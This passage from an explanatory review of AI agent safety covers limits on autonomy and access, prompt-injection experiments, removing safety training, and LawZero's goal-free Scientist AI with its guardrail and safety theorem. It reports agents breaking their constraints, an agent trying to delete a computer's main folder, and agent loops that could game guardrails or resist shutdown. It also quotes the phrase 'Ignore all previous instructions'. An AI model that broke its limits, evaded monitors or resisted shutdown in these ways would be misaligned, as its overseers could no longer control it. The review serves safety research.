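They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. At the lower levels of their scale, the model may choose which functions to use and when, but people decide which functions exist. Their definition therefore concerns who controls the program, and only indirectly how often a person steps in.

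Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how agents affect fourteen values. For several of these values, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An accurate agent saves its user time, for example, but an inaccurate one makes a chain of errors that somebody has to find and fix. For safety, security and privacy, they conclude that more autonomy means more risk. Their main reason is that developers who control an agent's code can block dangerous actions beforehand, for instance by preventing it from communicating with outsiders, but can't foresee every program that an agent might write for itself. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy, and they prefer agents that people keep some control over.

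In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for human involvement, but the people needed those other systems to find the mistake. A clerk who approves payments from an agent's own summary has nothing to compare it with. Human approval is probably most valuable when the approver has independent information and few enough decisions to think about each one.

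Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could make up for human error and irrationality. Some also expect AGI to be fully autonomous and hope it will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, even over AGI. Supervised AGI might deliver most of the same benefits, so this reply deals with the hope for AGI. But it doesn't really answer the point about human error, which is a reason to doubt the supervisors. In the experiment with Claude Code, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. However, an agent whose commands must pass a check is not fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition.

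Zheng and colleagues favour a less absolute rule. They allow A5 in principle but demand much stronger justification and safeguards for it, and they expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3. TrustX objects that an argument against building certain agents doesn't give organisations a repeatable way to classify the agents they already have.

The review also counts kinds of risk without estimating how likely or how large they are, so it can't show that the risks of full autonomy always exceed the benefits. The definition is also hard to apply. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so whether the proposed ban covers them depends on whether they stay within constraints. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through their constraints. Because they had been given constraints, the ban as worded would not have covered them, although they did much of what Mitchell and colleagues feared.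 Their call for better ways to verify that agents can't override their limits may therefore be more useful than the ban.

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Limits on access work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. Bengio and colleagues found this to be one of the clearest areas of agreement about managing agents. Official guidance in Singapore, the United States and China supports it, though it was not yet an enforceable rule in July 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has no network access by default and can edit only the files in its current workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both file and network access, because someone who takes control of it could use either to get around a limit on the other.

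In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested a strict form of this principle in a simulated office. Their agents had up to 100 tools for handling email, calendars and files. Software hid each risky tool until the task required it and a trusted step had authorised its use. For example, the tool for sending an email appeared only after the recipient had been confirmed. The agents were then exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the messages an agent reads, such as an order to forward a conversation to a stranger.

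Seven language models each faced 240 such attacks. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of cases when the software offered whatever tool would advance the task without checking for authorisation, and in none when the software checked. With the check, the models still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool, but used about 17% more tokens on average.

The fall to zero is almost automatic, since an agent can't use a tool that the software doesn't offer. The more informative result is that the agents could still do their work, though this depended on the settings. With a scripted agent and a badly chosen setting, the software blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation.

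Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, and that it can't prevent an agent from misusing a tool it is authorised to use. The method also relies on the agent being unable to bypass the software that controls the tools, and OpenAI's agents got past comparable barriers. Minimal permissions are therefore a strong defence against blunders and hidden instructions, but a weaker one against a very capable agent with a reason to want more access.

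Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, think that training a model to respect its limits can't work by itself. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and they argue that the text the model reads doesn't contain this information. They cite an experiment in which a hidden instruction told an agent to delete a user's account as part of a test. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist hidden instructions obeyed in 78% of such attacks, apparently because the requests lacked the suspicious words it had learned to recognise. In another study they cite, models kept to the access they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. One reason was that broad tools often require less information than narrow ones. For example, searching a whole account takes less effort than specifying the right folder.

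Li and Zhao would call an action safe only if it does what the user intended, stays within the authority she granted and doesn't follow an attacker's instructions. Great skill therefore can't compensate for a system exceeding its authority. They want software outside the model to check each action against the permissions the user granted.

Their claim about training is too strong, because a developer can often state the permissions in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's good record in OpenAI's test suggests that a model can learn to respect them. But no test can rule out rare violations, and a company that relied on training alone would have nothing else to stop one, so it is better to combine training with external limits.

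### Limiting what a model can do

Approvals and minimal permissions do little against a user who wants to do harm, since that user may be the one giving the approval. In that case it is better if the model lacks the ability to help. Developers can train it for one narrow field, leave dangerous material out of its training text, or try to remove dangerous knowledge afterwards (unlearning).

A narrow model such as AlphaFold can be very useful, but it can't replace a general assistant. Toh and Jain think small models with deliberately limited ability would be good enough for education, where students mostly need to learn how AI works. Many businesses and researchers would not accept the same restriction.

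Filtering the training text lets a model remain general while it learns less about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after its release. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is less mature. They list making this removal last as a research priority, along with testing whether someone could train the knowledge back in.

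Durability matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Toh and Jain report that researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. The researchers only had to stop the model from refusing, because the knowledge was still there. Adding knowledge that a model never learned should be harder, since the attacker has to find suitable material first.

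An agent with web access may be able to look up what its developers filtered out, so a limit on ability can fail without a matching limit on affordances. Filtering also works better for facts than for general skills. A model that can repair security flaws must be able to find them, so it can also help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues put the best downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If one company limits its model and others don't, the limit may delay misuse by less than a year.

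### What the limits cost developers

Most of these limits take developers time, cost money or reduce performance. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers about risks in the agents they were building. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete the main folder of a computer. The developers often responded to risks by restricting the qualities that made their products agentic, in a broad sense that includes autonomy and adaptability.

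| What they restricted | Example | Developers who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Making the agent follow a fixed sequence of steps | 15 of 35 |
| Complexity of the environment | Giving the agent only tools with a narrow, clear purpose | 8 of 35 |
| Autonomy | Asking the user to confirm before the agent deletes a policy | 7 of 35 |
| Complexity of goals | Giving the agent easier problems | 5 of 35 |

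The most common complaint, from 22 developers, was that safeguards added engineering work, which continued after release because new attacks required new defences. Twelve said that safeguards reduced performance or usefulness. One said of restricting an agent's tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten said that safeguards competed with business priorities, nine mentioned time pressure and six mentioned reduced cost-efficiency, for instance from extra computation.

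Even a team willing to pay for safeguards could find them unreliable. Seventeen developers worried about inconsistent controls, many of which used language models to check other language models. Fifteen felt that some risks were not their responsibility. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's makers did not consider urgent, so the team had to work around it.

These numbers count only the developers who raised a subject in conversation, so they may understate how many had experienced it. All the developers worked for one large company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products. Developers elsewhere may have thought about the problem less.

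The interviews also help explain which limits companies adopt voluntarily. The developers prioritised risks that could make their product fail or drive away customers over wider effects such as job losses. Restricting an agent's autonomy or access immediately makes the product slower or less useful, while much of the benefit may go to people outside the company. Legal duties can change companies' priorities. Eleven of the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said they ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking regulations.

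## How could a highly capable system be built without goals?

Approvals, minimal permissions and filtered training data restrain a system that may still have goals. Another idea, older than today's language models, is to build a highly capable system that has no goals and therefore no reason to work around its restraints.

Bostrom's version is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In 2012 he, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined how people could control an oracle by keeping it in a "box", where it could affect the world only through its answers. This limits the actions available to the system but doesn't change its goals, so an oracle with goals could still choose answers that persuade its operators to let it out.

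Karnofsky's tool AI calculates and displays a result but leaves any action to a person. Eric Drexler's services model, from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), instead limits the scope of each system. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each completing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do most of what a general agent could, but none would need a long-term goal.

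Gwern's argument that agents outperform tools is a challenge to all these proposals. The proposals also lack a detailed training method that would stop a very capable system from acquiring goals.

### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to develop such a method. Its design, the Scientist AI, keeps intelligence as high as possible and limits the other two of the three pillars, affordances and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which give the same prediction for a falling apple whoever is sleeping under the tree.

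The central component is an estimator, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and explanations for the estimator to assess. Scaffolding around them controls which answers the system releases. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, and calls the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer.

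Bengio and colleagues want to train an AI in containment, using a method that makes it unlikely to develop preferences at all. Older work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already built. In an interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Those changes are still substantial, because the safety argument assumes that LawZero trains the estimator from scratch on the new data instead of starting from an existing language model.

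### Separating "X is true" from "someone said X"

A model that imitates human writing can pick up the writers' goals, and it learns their false claims along with their true ones. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training text so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems count as factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

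| Original text | Record in the training data | What remains to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature reading from Zagreb | The reading, as a fact | What caused it |
| "The Sun revolves around the Earth" | Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth | Whether it does |
| "Red is the best color" | A named person said that red is the best colour | What that person prefers |
| "Ignore all previous instructions" | Somebody wrote these words | Why they wrote them |

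If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that with contextualized data, the estimator would mainly learn about the people who make such claims. An instruction hidden in a document would also have much less influence, since the estimator would receive it as evidence about its author. An attacker who could corrupt the rewriting software might still succeed.

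Outside science, nearly all text would consist of communication acts ("A wrote X"), so the estimator might learn only what people tend to say. To prevent this, the generator must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for each act, and the estimator must give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain most of the data because one fact can account for many reports. If a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, that fact explains the laboratory notes, the patients' dizziness and the reviews in several languages.

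This is convincing where physical evidence is plentiful, but less so where many people make the same mistake for the same reason, because a shared mistake can also explain many reports at once. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption to test. One proposed test is to ask the estimator pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what somebody said. The researchers have specified what contextualization must achieve, but not a finished algorithm for it.

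### Training the estimator towards Bayesian probabilities

LawZero trains the estimator to approximate the answers that Bayes' rule would give after taking account of all the training data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

In this formula, y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, and D_n is the set of n training records. P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. It covers a very wide range of possible explanations and gives more weight to simpler ones.

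A made-up example shows how this differs from imitating text. Many people online say that a herb cures migraines. The prior probability that it does is 10%. Enthusiastic posts would appear with a probability of 90% if the herb worked and 80% if it didn't, because some migraines go away by themselves. The posts therefore raise the probability only slightly:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

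A clinical trial then gives a positive result, which was 80% likely if the herb works and 5% likely if it doesn't. The probability that the herb works rises to 67%. A language model that had learned to continue the posts might have recommended the herb before anyone ran the trial.

Bengio and colleagues call the estimator honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the design of the model, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest estimator can still be wrong because of poor data or too little computation. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages their predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that it has no drive to run an experiment that would show which theory is right.

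Confident mistakes are especially worrying in a system that people use for safety. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution using a number ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the estimator fails when it gives a statement a probability above 95% but the exact Bayesian answer is below 90%, or when it gives a probability below 5% but the exact answer is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation. But the proof assumes that the estimator's answers converge to the Bayesian ones on the questions people ask, so it mainly restates that assumption in a more practical form.

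An estimator might also learn things that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that his design doesn't fully solve it. He argues that the system may not reveal everything it has learned but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety.

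### Consequence invariance

The estimator starts as a random network, which has no coherent goals, and training moves it towards Bayesian probabilities, which don't favour any outcome. The risk is that it acquires a goal during training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who also has to forecast the result. He could ensure his forecast is accurate by predicting a loss and then playing badly.

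Consequence invariance is meant to remove any such incentive. It requires that no part of the training process reward, penalise or select an estimator because of what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning based on outcomes in the world. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, because that version might have made its own forecasts come true. Developers must instead compare versions on the fixed training data. They can add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records.

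The estimator can still learn to predict consequences. For example, training may correct it when it misjudges how likely a speech is to start a riot, but must not reward it for giving an answer that starts or prevents a riot.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Some forecasts affect the likelihood of what they predict. If a trusted system announced a 5% chance that a bank would fail this week, customers might stay calm and the chance might really be 5%. If it announced 90%, customers might rush to withdraw their money and raise the chance to 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system trained only for accuracy would have no basis for choosing between them, and a hidden goal could determine which one it gave.

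LawZero's answer is to separate the estimator's prediction from the choice of what to publish. In training, the estimator answers questions of the form "If the published answer were q, how likely would the event be?" for different values of q. The published answer is treated as something set from outside, and no training signal passes back through it. A forecast q is consistent if it satisfies:

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

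Q is the estimator's probability, and "do" marks an action someone takes rather than a fact someone observes. In the bank example, 5% and 90% both satisfy the equation. The scaffolding chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffolding can publish the one that comes closest.

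The approach draws on earlier work on oracles. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 scoring an oracle only when nobody had read its answer, so that it could gain nothing by influencing its readers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to the "if" questions is still an open problem.

A toy example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much an accurate forecaster can steer outcomes. A marker moves left or right along a numbered line, one step at a time. Its chance of moving right is whatever the published forecast says, within limits of 25% and 75%. The forecaster could guide the marker to +5, while keeping every forecast accurate, by forecasting a 70% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below +5 and a 30% chance whenever it was above.

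The formal definition of consequence invariance excludes this strategy. It requires an estimator's answers to stay the same when futures that were equally probable beforehand are swapped, such as a future and its mirror image. An estimator that pushes the marker right at −2 must then push it left equally hard at +2, so it can't steer towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many of these symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every estimator it produces along the way, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

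### A free generator and a neutral estimator

An estimator that only returns probabilities can't produce new hypotheses or arguments, so the generator does this. LawZero doesn't require the generator to be neutral, and allows its arguments to be misleading or even self-serving, because the estimator evaluates each step. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to the separation between the police and the courts. It also resembles checking a solved sudoku, which anyone can do without trusting the person who solved it.

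To answer a hard question, the generator proposes intermediate statements that might matter, and the estimator gives each a probability. The system averages over the possibilities and can show the user the intermediate statements as an explanation. LawZero hopes this will also make hidden goals easier to find, because predictions would have to pass through reasoning that people can read.

Checking a generator's output may be harder than checking a sudoku solution, because the generator can mislead by leaving out an important possibility, even if every statement it proposes gets a fair probability. Sampling many different explanations reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it if the generator omits the same possibility every time.

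### One question through the whole system

LawZero illustrates the process with a user who wants to know whether three steps, X, Y and Z, would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The 55% and 30% in the next table come from LawZero, and the other numbers are invented to complete the example.

| Stage | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The generator suggests that success depends on whether step Y produces a certain compound | The estimator gives this a 60% chance |
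| Estimate | The estimator gives an 85% chance of success with the compound and 10% without it: 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10% | 55% |
| Risk of answering | The estimator predicts how likely a listed harm is if the user sees "55%" | 30% |
| Risk of silence | It predicts how likely the same harm is if the user gets no answer | 1% |
| Decision | The scaffolding compares the two risks | It withholds the answer |

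The part of the system that makes this comparison is the guardrail. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Increase in risk = log(0.30 / 0.70) − log(0.01 / 0.99) = 3.75

The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold the designers have chosen. Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 10,000 would score even higher, at 4.6, although the catastrophe would still be unlikely.

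The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for a question about toxins, but a doctor treating an emergency may need an answer, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases require separate analysis. The guardrail also selects answers for their consequences, which the estimator is not supposed to do. But the designers have written the guardrail's goal into the code, where anyone with access can inspect it.

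For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest limiting users to questions about facts and barring questions about the behaviour of agents. Otherwise, someone could get a recipe for a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do.

### The 2026 safety theorem

Training produces a very large number of imperfect estimators before it gets close to the Bayesian answers, and one of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this at every step of training.

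The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how far the system may raise its log-odds compared with never answering at all. An estimator is dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with the guardrail in place. The theorem states that:

Probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting all possible estimators into narrow bands by training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most one estimator in a billion in any band was dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million.

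The proof takes only a few lines if C_bad is assumed to be finite. Bengio and colleagues argue for the important claims, that R_shell and C_bad are both small, but do not prove them.

Dangerous estimators should be rare. The guardrail relies on the estimator's predictions, so a major harm usually requires the estimator to misjudge many risks in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users seriously ill. Its guardrail might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of the estimators in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

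They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single network's mistakes are usually related. One misconception about what counts as encouragement could let through thousands of harmful replies, so the real share could be far larger.

An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats an estimator's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. If an estimator answers a million questions and 100 of them matter for a particular harm, a random direction puts an average of only 0.01% of the total squared error on those 100. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they receive 1% or more is below 10^−7,800. This result holds only if every direction is equally likely. It can fail if training leaves the estimator's answers to safety questions poorly constrained, so Bengio and colleagues require training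 to include a substantial share of such questions.

Consequence-invariant training should not favour dangerous estimators. Reinforcement learning can find a rare harmful strategy because each step towards the reward improves the score, but consequence-invariant training provides no such step-by-step feedback. It also penalises departures from the Bayesian answers, including underestimates of harm. It could still favour dangerous estimators by accident, if they shared some feature that training rewards for another reason. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for such features by checking whether measurements available during training can predict which estimators are dangerous.

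The theorem needs some further assumptions before it can support a claim that the system is safe:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Only the exact Bayesian answers give zero training error | Training could settle on something else |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results | Honest answers could serve somebody's plan |
| The data contain enough information to recognise the hazards | An honest estimator could overlook a real danger |
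| The guardrail would be adequate if the estimator were perfect | Many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk |

A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. As computation increases without limit, the estimator approaches the Bayesian answers, and the system becomes as safe as a perfect estimator with the same guardrail. The result doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

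The argument covers only hidden goals in the estimator. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several estimators interacting, or agents that people build on top of the estimator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also describes these limits, but it says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is too broad because, although accuracy and the absence of hidden goals may well support each other, a guardrail that withholds answers makes the system less useful.

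The central claim is at least falsifiable. Researchers could train many small estimators, group them into bands by training error and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be weaker evidence because the search might have missed them.

### Judging other systems and helping researchers

LawZero first intends to use its Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. For example, the Scientist AI could have estimated the chance that a command from Replit's coding agent would destroy live data. To do this well, it would have needed to know that Replit used the same database for testing and for the live application.

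The other main use is research. Scientists could ask whether a drug is likely to treat a lung disease or whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, and the generator could suggest new hypotheses. The system could search databases or use other tools, but only through scaffolding with explicit rules, and only to make its answer to the current question more accurate. It would not run experiments on its own initiative.

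Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with a Scientist AI guardrail is still an agent. LawZero is also working on agents built on the estimator. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover such agents.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

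LawZero does not appear to have published performance figures for the Scientist AI, such as how accurate its forecasts are or how many harmful actions its guardrail catches. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work was under way and that LawZero would test each component at increasing scales.

The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested ordinary language models rather than the Scientist AI. Researchers altered the activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to safety because developers sometimes make one of these alterations during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

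LawZero is small compared with the companies whose systems it hopes to monitor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components, but did not state the amount. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

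## Would removing agency keep a system within human control?

One question about control of an AI system is whether the system would resist people who tried to correct or stop it. A separate question is whether people would keep control of what anyone does with it. A nuclear reactor, for example, does not resist being shut down, but governments still guard the fuel.

The Scientist AI mainly addresses the question about resistance. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a highly intelligent system without goals, however many affordances it had, would have no reason to use them in any particular direction. This is nearly true by definition, since resisting a shutdown means acting to prevent it. The disputes are about whether training would produce such a system and whether it would remain without goals once people used it.

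### When software acts on the answers

Suppose a trader writes a short program that queries a predictor about what an expert with £10,000 would buy next. The program places the order, adds the result to its next query and repeats the process. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe such a loop and accept that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. The predictor starts afresh with each query, but the growing record of results gives the loop a memory and some awareness of its situation.

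The trading program as a whole is therefore an agent, though the predictor inside it is not. LawZero intends to build agents on its own predictor in a similar way. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes installing a software patch, which the guardrail then checks.

The designers reply that any goal would then be in code that people can read, rather than hidden inside a neural network. This is an advantage because an operator could change the goal by editing a line, and nothing in the predictor would bias it toward the old goal.

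A written goal can lead to steps that nobody wrote down. If a scaffold queries a predictor for the plan most likely to keep a website online for a year, an accurate answer might include preventing administrators from switching off the server. The predictor would not be pursuing that outcome, but a program that carried out the plan would still resist control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that requesting plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals, even if the predictor was trained without rewards.

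The guardrail is supposed to reject such a plan, and it relies on a predictor with no stake in the outcome. But an agent that searches hard enough may find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, it will almost always stop an agent that submits only one. An agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans and keeps those that pass will end up with about ten.

LawZero may be able to offer a safe component, but the safety of the whole system will also depend on the scaffold and who writes it. *AI Safety* therefore recommends independent verification and operational controls across the system, as well as a trustworthy predictor.

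### Is a classifier of chess moves a player?

In online discussion of the 2025 paper, critics objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper counts a chess program as goal-directed but not an ordinary classifier, yet someone could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality. If a person then always plays the move with the best label, the classifier is in effect playing chess, although nothing about it has changed except the name for its outputs. People can also describe any chat model as "merely" predicting the next word, so a harmless-sounding description proves very little about a system.

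Taken further, this would mean that an oracle is either useless, because nobody acts on its answers, or just as much an agent as any other system. A defender of the distinction replied that it depends on how a system selects its outputs. A powerful agent selects them for their effects, so its answers would change if it expected people to respond differently, while an oracle selects them by a fixed criterion, such as truth, regardless of how people will respond.

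One can apply this reply to the chess classifier by changing what the person does with the labels:

| What the person does | A classifier that rates moves by quality | A system that wants this player to win |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the move labelled best | Labels the strongest move best | Labels the strongest move best |
| Plays the move labelled worst | Still labels the strongest move best | Labels the strongest move worst |

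The two systems are indistinguishable in ordinary use and differ only when the response to their answers changes. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to identify agents, so the distinction is real. But a person and the classifier together are still an effective chess player if the person always follows its advice.

The critics had a good answer to this, which was that people will ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then use that code, rather than use its answers in random ways. If everyone used it this directly, an oracle trained only for truth might still push events in a consistent direction. Its builders would then have the same problem as with the trading program, with people in place of the scaffold.

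The defender also argued that training methods lie on a spectrum:

| What the training signal depends on | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant outcomes in the world | A system that acts many times a second for years and gets its feedback from a company's share price | Almost certainly a powerful agent, if it is competent |
| Outcomes of shorter, more isolated tasks | Reinforcement learning for current language models | Some agency |
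| The output itself | A predictor that learns from a fixed set of data | Much less agency |

Even a method at the bottom of the table can produce an agent if the training data are an agent's outputs, because the system may learn to imitate them. Human writing is the output of agents, so LawZero's rewriting of its training text matters as much as its choice of training signal.

One critic accepted the spectrum but argued that, for a given level of ability, the safer training method could produce the more dangerous system. If society insisted on an AI that could cure a particular cancer, training without feedback from outcomes might need far more computation to reach that ability, and more computation might make hidden agency more likely. As an extreme case, the critic imagined choosing a network's internal settings at random until one network happened to predict well. This method would use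 no feedback about consequences, but few people would consider the result safer.

According to the 2025 paper, by contrast, more computation should make the Scientist AI safer. Even a network chosen at random would probably be harmless if Bengio is right that agentic predictors are extremely rare, which is the idea behind LawZero's theorem.

Part of the argument is that hidden goals make a theory longer. Bengio and colleagues give shorter theories a higher prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of description, so adding ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before seeing any data. Planning towards a hidden goal would also use computation that the network needs for accurate prediction. This is a reasonable argument against elaborate hidden goals, but it is weaker if the network already contains most of what a planner needs. It might,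 because it has to predict people who make plans.

Developers can make a system less agentic without knowing exactly where agency begins, so the lack of a sharp line does not defeat the proposal. The critic agreed that LawZero's methods probably do make systems less agentic. But calling a system non-agentic guarantees nothing, and nobody yet knows whether the methods would still work at superhuman capability.

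### Forecasts nobody published

Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a further objection. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of an AI so respected that people vote for whichever candidate it says will win. As in the bank example, LawZero's remedy is to have the predictor answer an "if" question about each forecast the system might publish.

Getting those answers right is difficult because only one forecast is published for a given election, so nobody observes what would have happened after the others. A predictor can learn something from past polls that influenced voters, but there are few precedents for a machine that millions of people believe. This open problem matters for hidden goals as well as for accuracy, because a bias is most likely to survive where observations can't expose it.

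The 2025 paper suggests another approach, asking for the probability assuming the answer will have no influence, for instance because someone deletes it unread. This works for an eclipse, which a forecast can't affect, but an election forecast made this way may be badly wrong once people read it.

The assumption can also cause a mathematical problem. The probability of Y given X is:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

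If the predictor's data rule out X, the fraction on the right is zero divided by zero, which has no definite value. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, which is what the assumption was supposed to prevent. Users would have to avoid asking the system to suppose anything that contradicts what it has learned.

Even perfect answers would leave a choice about what to publish. The scaffolding could prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. It could also, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, pick the one that commits least about the future. In the election, the forecasts may tie under both rules. However the scaffolding broke the tie, it would choose the winner, so withholding the forecast seems the only acceptable option.

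This difficulty doesn't arise for many scientific questions, since a forecast doesn't change whether a molecule binds to a protein. The objection therefore limits the system's safe uses more than it undermines the design. But the limit is considerable, because governments and businesses will want forecasts of markets, elections and wars.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero's theorem covers the predictor but not every product that contains it. One gap is that risk can build up over a long series of answers, even if each one passes the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.1, which multiplies the odds by up to about 1.1. If 100 answers each came close to this limit and their effects added up, the log-odds would rise by about 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about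 2%. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest giving the whole deployment a fixed risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

The designers also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be that robust, because nothing in training rewards the predictor for exploiting it. This is reasonable for a predictor that only answers questions, but it doesn't cover the whole system when an agent is searching for plans that will pass the guardrail.

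Refusing to act may be unsafe in a way that refusing to answer usually isn't. For example, software controlling a chemical reaction can't safely stop halfway. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a cautious default action, which somebody would have to design for each setting. The theorem also covers only a single predictor. If many companies used copies of the same predictor, the copies would presumably make the same mistakes at the same time.

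The mathematical guarantee may not cover the version that people use first. It depends on training a model from scratch, which is expensive. The short-term plan in 2025 was to adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this would lose the guarantee, though he thought the result would probably be fine anyway. An early guardrail could be very useful, but its buyers would need evidence from tests, as they do for any other AI product.

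### Misuse needs no agency in the machine

Removing agency helps least with the second kind of control. The 2025 paper lists ways someone could misuse a Scientist AI, including designing biological weapons, improving explosives and working out how to suppress a political opposition. An honest predictor might be more useful to a criminal than a deceptive one, because it would accurately predict which plans were likely to work.

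The guardrail can block answers to such questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues add that access to the system will have to be restricted and regulated. These measures work against customers who reach the predictor through a controlled service, but not against its owner. The guardrail's threshold is a setting in the scaffolding, so the owner, or a thief with a complete copy, could raise the threshold or remove the check.

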